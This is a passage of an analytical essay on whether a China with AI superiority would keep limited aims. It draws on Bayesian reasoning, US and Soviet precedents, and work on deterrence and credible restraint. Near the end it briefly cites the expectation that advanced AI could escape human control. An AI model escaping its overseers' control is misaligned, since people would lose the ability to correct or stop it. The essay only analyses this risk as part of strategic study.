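A weak state will usually stay peaceful whether its aims are limited or concealed, so seeing peace hardly helps us tell the two apart. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little it helps. The numbers here are invented for illustration and are not estimates about China. Suppose we think limited aims and concealed aims are equally likely. A weak state with limited aims has a 95 per cent chance of staying peaceful for 30 years. One with concealed aims has a 90 per cent chance, because it might lose patience. After 30 peaceful years, the probability that its aims are limited is:

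(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.51

Three decades of peace have raised our estimate of the chance that China would stay peaceful without constraint from 50 per cent to 51. The years are not independent evidence, because a government that had decided to wait until it was unconstrained would be peaceful in all of them.

Now suppose the state becomes strong enough to take a disputed province easily from a weak neighbour, but instead signs a treaty giving up most of its claim. We might put the chance of this at 60 per cent for a state with limited aims, but only 15 per cent for one with concealed aims, which would do better to leave the dispute open.

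| Evidence so far | Chance of this if aims are limited | Chance of this if aims are concealed | Probability that aims are limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | — | 50% |
| 30 peaceful years while weak | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Then a generous treaty while strong | 60% | 15% | 81% |

We learn far more from the single treaty than from the 30 years. China's border settlements are the closest real evidence of this kind, especially the one with Tajikistan, which could not have resisted. But a patient state might also give away some barren mountains to look trustworthy. If we raised the 15 per cent to 45 to allow for that, the final figure would drop from 81 per cent to 58. A concession is therefore stronger evidence when the state gives up something more valuable.

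Even a major concession would not rule out larger aims later. A government could sincerely sign a treaty giving up a province, then want it back 20 years later, when the country had become much stronger. Likewise, a leak of all the Politburo's files might reveal a hidden plan, but it would not reveal ambitions that China's leaders had yet to form.

### China as it grew stronger

China's economy grew from about $1.2 trillion in 2000 to nearly $19 trillion in 2024, so its conduct over that period is one test of whether its aims grow with its power. Its territorial claims barely changed, apart from a new one against Bhutan, which suggests that its aims are limited. But China also began punishing foreign governments for a wider range of acts, patrolled far more of the South China Sea and offered Taiwan worse terms. Growing aims explain these changes better, unless China had always wanted to do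 these things and had previously lacked the power.

We can compare Swaine and Tellis's forecast with what happened. They expected China's calculative strategy to last until at least 2015–2020, and more likely 2020–2025, followed by a transition of one or two decades. They thought the most likely outcome after that was a more assertive China, which would insist on its own terms in territorial disputes, use force more readily, acquire allies and clients, and seek pre-eminence first in Asia and then globally.

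The forecast was partly right. China has become much more assertive at sea, and this started earlier than predicted, at Scarborough Shoal in 2012. But China has not fought a war or built a network of allies. It may be partway through the predicted transition, and the forecast covers such a long period that it will be hard to call wrong before the 2040s.

The insecurity explanation fits the 1990s, when a nervous government gave up land in exchange for peaceful borders. It fits Xinjiang less well, because the harshest repression there came when China was much stronger.

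This test is also flawed because China came to depend more on foreign markets, oil and technology as it grew stronger, so it had more to lose by using its new strength. AI superiority could increase China's power while reducing its dependence on other countries, a combination that has not occurred since 2000.

### From distant states to ruled territories

We can also compare places over which China has different amounts of control at the same time.

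| China's control | Example | What Beijing demands |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Brazil | Respect for its position on Taiwan and a few other subjects |
| Strong economic influence | Laos | The same, plus repayment and help with Chinese fugitives |
| Power over daily supplies | Armed groups in northern Myanmar | Obedience on fighting, trade and border crime |
| Sovereignty, with promised autonomy | Hong Kong | No organised opposition to CCP rule |
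| Direct rule | Tibet and Xinjiang | Loyalty in politics, schooling and religion |

Beijing demands more where it has more control. If control is the reason, AI superiority could gradually subject other countries to the demands shown lower in the table. But China claims only the places in the last two rows as its own territory, and those claims could explain the pattern equally well.

Laos and northern Myanmar help separate the effects of China's power from those of its territorial claims, because China has great power over both but claims neither. Its demands there have grown with its interests but fall well short of governing either place. China also accounts for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade and could probably ruin its economy. Beijing has supported UN sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons, but it has not tried to replace the Kim family or run the country.

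These cases suggest that China's aims are limited, but it would have reasons to hold back in both places even if it wanted more. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and its collapse could send refugees into China and bring American troops to the border. Myanmar's armed groups can disrupt Chinese trade. AI superiority might remove some of these reasons for restraint.

### What other dominant states did

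Mearsheimer uses the United States as a precedent more than any other country. In 1823 President James Monroe told Europe's powers to stop colonising the Americas, but his country was too weak to enforce this. Mearsheimer notes in The National Interest that it could by the end of the century. In 1895 Washington pressed Britain to accept arbitration over Venezuela's border, claiming to be "practically sovereign" on the continent. Up to that point the American story resembles China's in the South China Sea, where China also became strong enough to enforce an old claim.

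American aims then grew. After defeating Spain in 1898, the United States took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, none of which it had claimed ten years earlier. Perhaps 200,000 Filipino civilians died from violence, hunger and disease in the war that followed. In 1904 President Theodore Roosevelt used Monroe's rule against European interference to justify American interference. US troops later occupied Haiti for 19 years.

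But the United States did not keep expanding as it grew stronger. It gave up its formal right to intervene in Cuba and withdrew from Haiti in 1934. It never tried to conquer Canada in the twentieth century, though Canada could hardly have stopped it. It still enforced red lines in the region, such as warning Moscow in 1970 not to build a naval base in Cuba, and it helped overthrow several governments it thought hostile. The National Interest treats this heavy-handed supervision, rather than conquest, as the model of how a dominant China would behave.

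The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the closest precedent for a decisive strategic advantage. The United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union or bring down its government. This restraint is encouraging, but the advantage was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

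After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no state could match American power. The United States used force for a wider range of reasons, including stopping atrocities in Kosovo and removing Saddam Hussein in Iraq. The US-led NATO alliance grew from 16 members to 32, mostly because countries asked to join. The United States closed its large naval base in the Philippines in 1992 after the Philippine Senate refused to renew the lease. It annexed no country during the 1990s and 2000s, but it intervened much more often in how other countries were governed.

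The Soviet Union treated its neighbours in very different ways. By 1948 communists under Soviet protection ruled most of Eastern Europe. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory but kept its democracy, on the understanding that it would not join an alliance against Moscow. Soviet troops left Austria in 1955 when it agreed to be neutral. Stalin wanted a barrier against Germany and already had his army in Poland and Hungary, while the Finns had shown how hard they would be to conquer.

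In 1989 the Soviet Union still had about half a million troops in Eastern Europe, yet Mikhail Gorbachev let its communist governments fall. The Soviet economy was in trouble, but earlier leaders had sent in tanks when circumstances were less desperate. Gorbachev's beliefs about what Soviet security required had changed, much as Legro's theory predicts.

Two countries make a very small sample, and both had ideologies they wanted to spread. Still, both expanded their demands after becoming dominant. They supervised neighbours more often than they annexed them, and protecting a sphere of influence gave each country new reasons to intervene. China has no comparable creed to export today, but Swaine and Tellis thought an assertive China might develop one by starting to present its national interests as universal values.

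### Which constraints would go

AI superiority would not remove every constraint on China at once. The estimates below are rough and assume that China keeps its lead long enough to use it.

| Constraint | If China led by a year or two | If China had a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Intact | Weaker, but perhaps not gone |
| American and allied conventional forces | Somewhat weaker | Mostly gone |
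| Hostile alliances | Intact, perhaps stronger | Mostly gone |
| Lost trade and supplies | Mostly intact | Much weaker |
| Distance | Mostly intact | Weaker |
| Shortage of loyal enforcers | Somewhat weaker | Much weaker |
| Fear of unrest at home | Mostly intact | Depends on how well surveillance works |

Nuclear retaliation may be the most durable constraint. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether an AI far beyond human ability could disarm a nuclear power. Delaney writes about an American lead but says the same reasoning applies if China is ahead. Governments can protect the computers that control nuclear weapons from most hacking by keeping them off outside networks. An attacker might send swarms of tiny drones to jam missile launchers, but it would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads could survive.

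Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which lets the leader get its way while losing almost nothing. If China could defeat the United States but might lose Shanghai in the process, its advantage would only be decisive, and it would still have a strong reason to leave the United States alone.

That protection is much less help to countries without nuclear weapons. Japan and the Philippines rely on an American promise to defend them, and Taiwan has no clear promise. An American president might risk Los Angeles to save the United States from conquest but not to save Manila. China could therefore remain deterred from attacking America while being free to treat most of its neighbours almost as it liked.

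The need for trade would probably weaken more slowly than military constraints. China would have to build automated factories and find substitutes for foreign oil, food and minerals before it could stop caring about lost trade. But Swaine and Tellis doubt that trade prevents wars. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

A country can also win a war and then fail to control the people it defeated. The United States defeated Iraq's army in about three weeks in 2003 but failed for years to control the country. AI surveillance could make up for a shortage of local helpers, but it would not give the population a reason to cooperate.

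Even if occupying other countries cost less, a dominant China would not necessarily want to do it, because it could buy most of what a country produces and often get political obedience by threatening to cut off supplies. Conquest would make more sense if China wanted minerals that a government refused to sell, or wanted to silence a population rather than a few officials. China might also become an occupier unintentionally if it overthrew a hostile government and found nobody willing to run the country on its behalf.

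### Can a leading state bind itself?

A country approaching AI superiority would have good reason to reassure its rivals, who might otherwise attack before it got there. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

They describe two main difficulties. First, the leading state's power changes, so a penalty that looks enormous today, such as losing $100 billion, might be trivial once AI had multiplied its economy. Second, its intentions may change, because new leaders take over or because the prospect of dominance tempts the existing ones.

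Patell and Guest use a simple game to show why promises are hard to believe. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but State B does not. A sends a signal of restraint, and B then chooses whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B.

Suppose A signals by spending money up front. An aggressive A will spend just as much as a restrained one, because avoiding an early war gives it the chance to dominate later, so B can't tell from the spending which type A is. This is the same problem as in the Bayesian example, except that here the concealment follows from A's incentives instead of being assumed.

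A penalty that A would face only if it broke its promise can work better. But the penalty has to be at least as large as what an aggressive A would gain from domination. Even then, B may not learn which kind of state it faces, only that both kinds would hold back.

The possibility that A changes makes matters worse. If a preventive war would do B 10 units of harm and domination would do it 100, B should wait only if it thinks the chance of A turning aggressive is 10 per cent or less. These numbers are also illustrative, but in general, the worse domination would be, the smaller the risk B can accept.

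Some of the proposed remedies are inventive, but each has an obvious weakness. A country leading in AI could keep many of its chips in a foreign state and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the country attacked anyone, but it might seize the chips by force. It could build weapons that physically cannot fire first, but it might trick them into detecting an attack. It could also train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, but it might train another AI in a hidden data centre.

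Some measures that make a country's promises believable would be harder for China to adopt than for the United States. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, so that a president who broke a promise would face opposition at home. China's parliament does not oppose the party's leaders, and its courts cannot overrule them. The party's treatment of Hong Kong has also made its written promises less believable. Other countries would therefore want physical safeguards that they could inspect, but Beijing has usually been reluctant to allow inspections near its military.

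Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has kept that promise, but for most of that time its arsenal was so small that striking first would have been suicidal. The promise would really be tested only if AI made a successful first strike possible.

Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything a state could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest are more hopeful, mainly because real rivals would be uncertain. Rivals might doubt that such an advantage was possible, or expect to catch up within a few years. Partial reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war, but other countries could not rely on it afterwards, since a promise that persuades a rival not to attack can still be broken later.

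### Would the same people be in charge?

Xi turned 73 in 2026. If China gained AI superiority within a few years, he would probably still be in power, and his conduct since 2012 would be the most relevant part of the record. If China took 20 years to gain that superiority, someone else would decide how to use it.

A more open political system would not necessarily make China safer for other countries, at least at first. Swaine and Tellis cite research by Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder, who found that countries that moved quickly from autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight wars in the following decade as states that remained autocracies. Politicians competing for support where institutions are weak can gain a lot by appealing to nationalism.

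Forecasts about China's politics have also proved wrong. Swaine and Tellis described a leadership that was becoming more consultative and more bound by rules, but in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi has concentrated power in his own hands.

Success could also change what China wants. Scobell and He suggest that absorbing Taiwan could widen Beijing's ambitions, though they consider a seizure very unlikely in the near future. The PLA would no longer need to prepare for a war over Taiwan, its main focus, and could turn to the East and South China Seas, and perhaps to making the western Pacific a Chinese sphere of influence. But the Communist Party, which has promised national rejuvenation for decades, might instead be satisfied once it had Taiwan, or be kept busy governing a hostile island.

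AI could also change who holds power inside China. Wei Dai expects advanced AI to either escape human control or radically change the winning country's power structure or values, which would make that country's past conduct a poor guide. If AI systems also replaced many of the officials whose doubts or incompetence can slow a leader down, the leader's personal wishes would matter more.

Mao was the only PRC leader whom almost nobody could restrain. In 1967 his government was backing communist insurgents in Burma and denouncing both superpowers, but five years later he welcomed Richard Nixon to Beijing.
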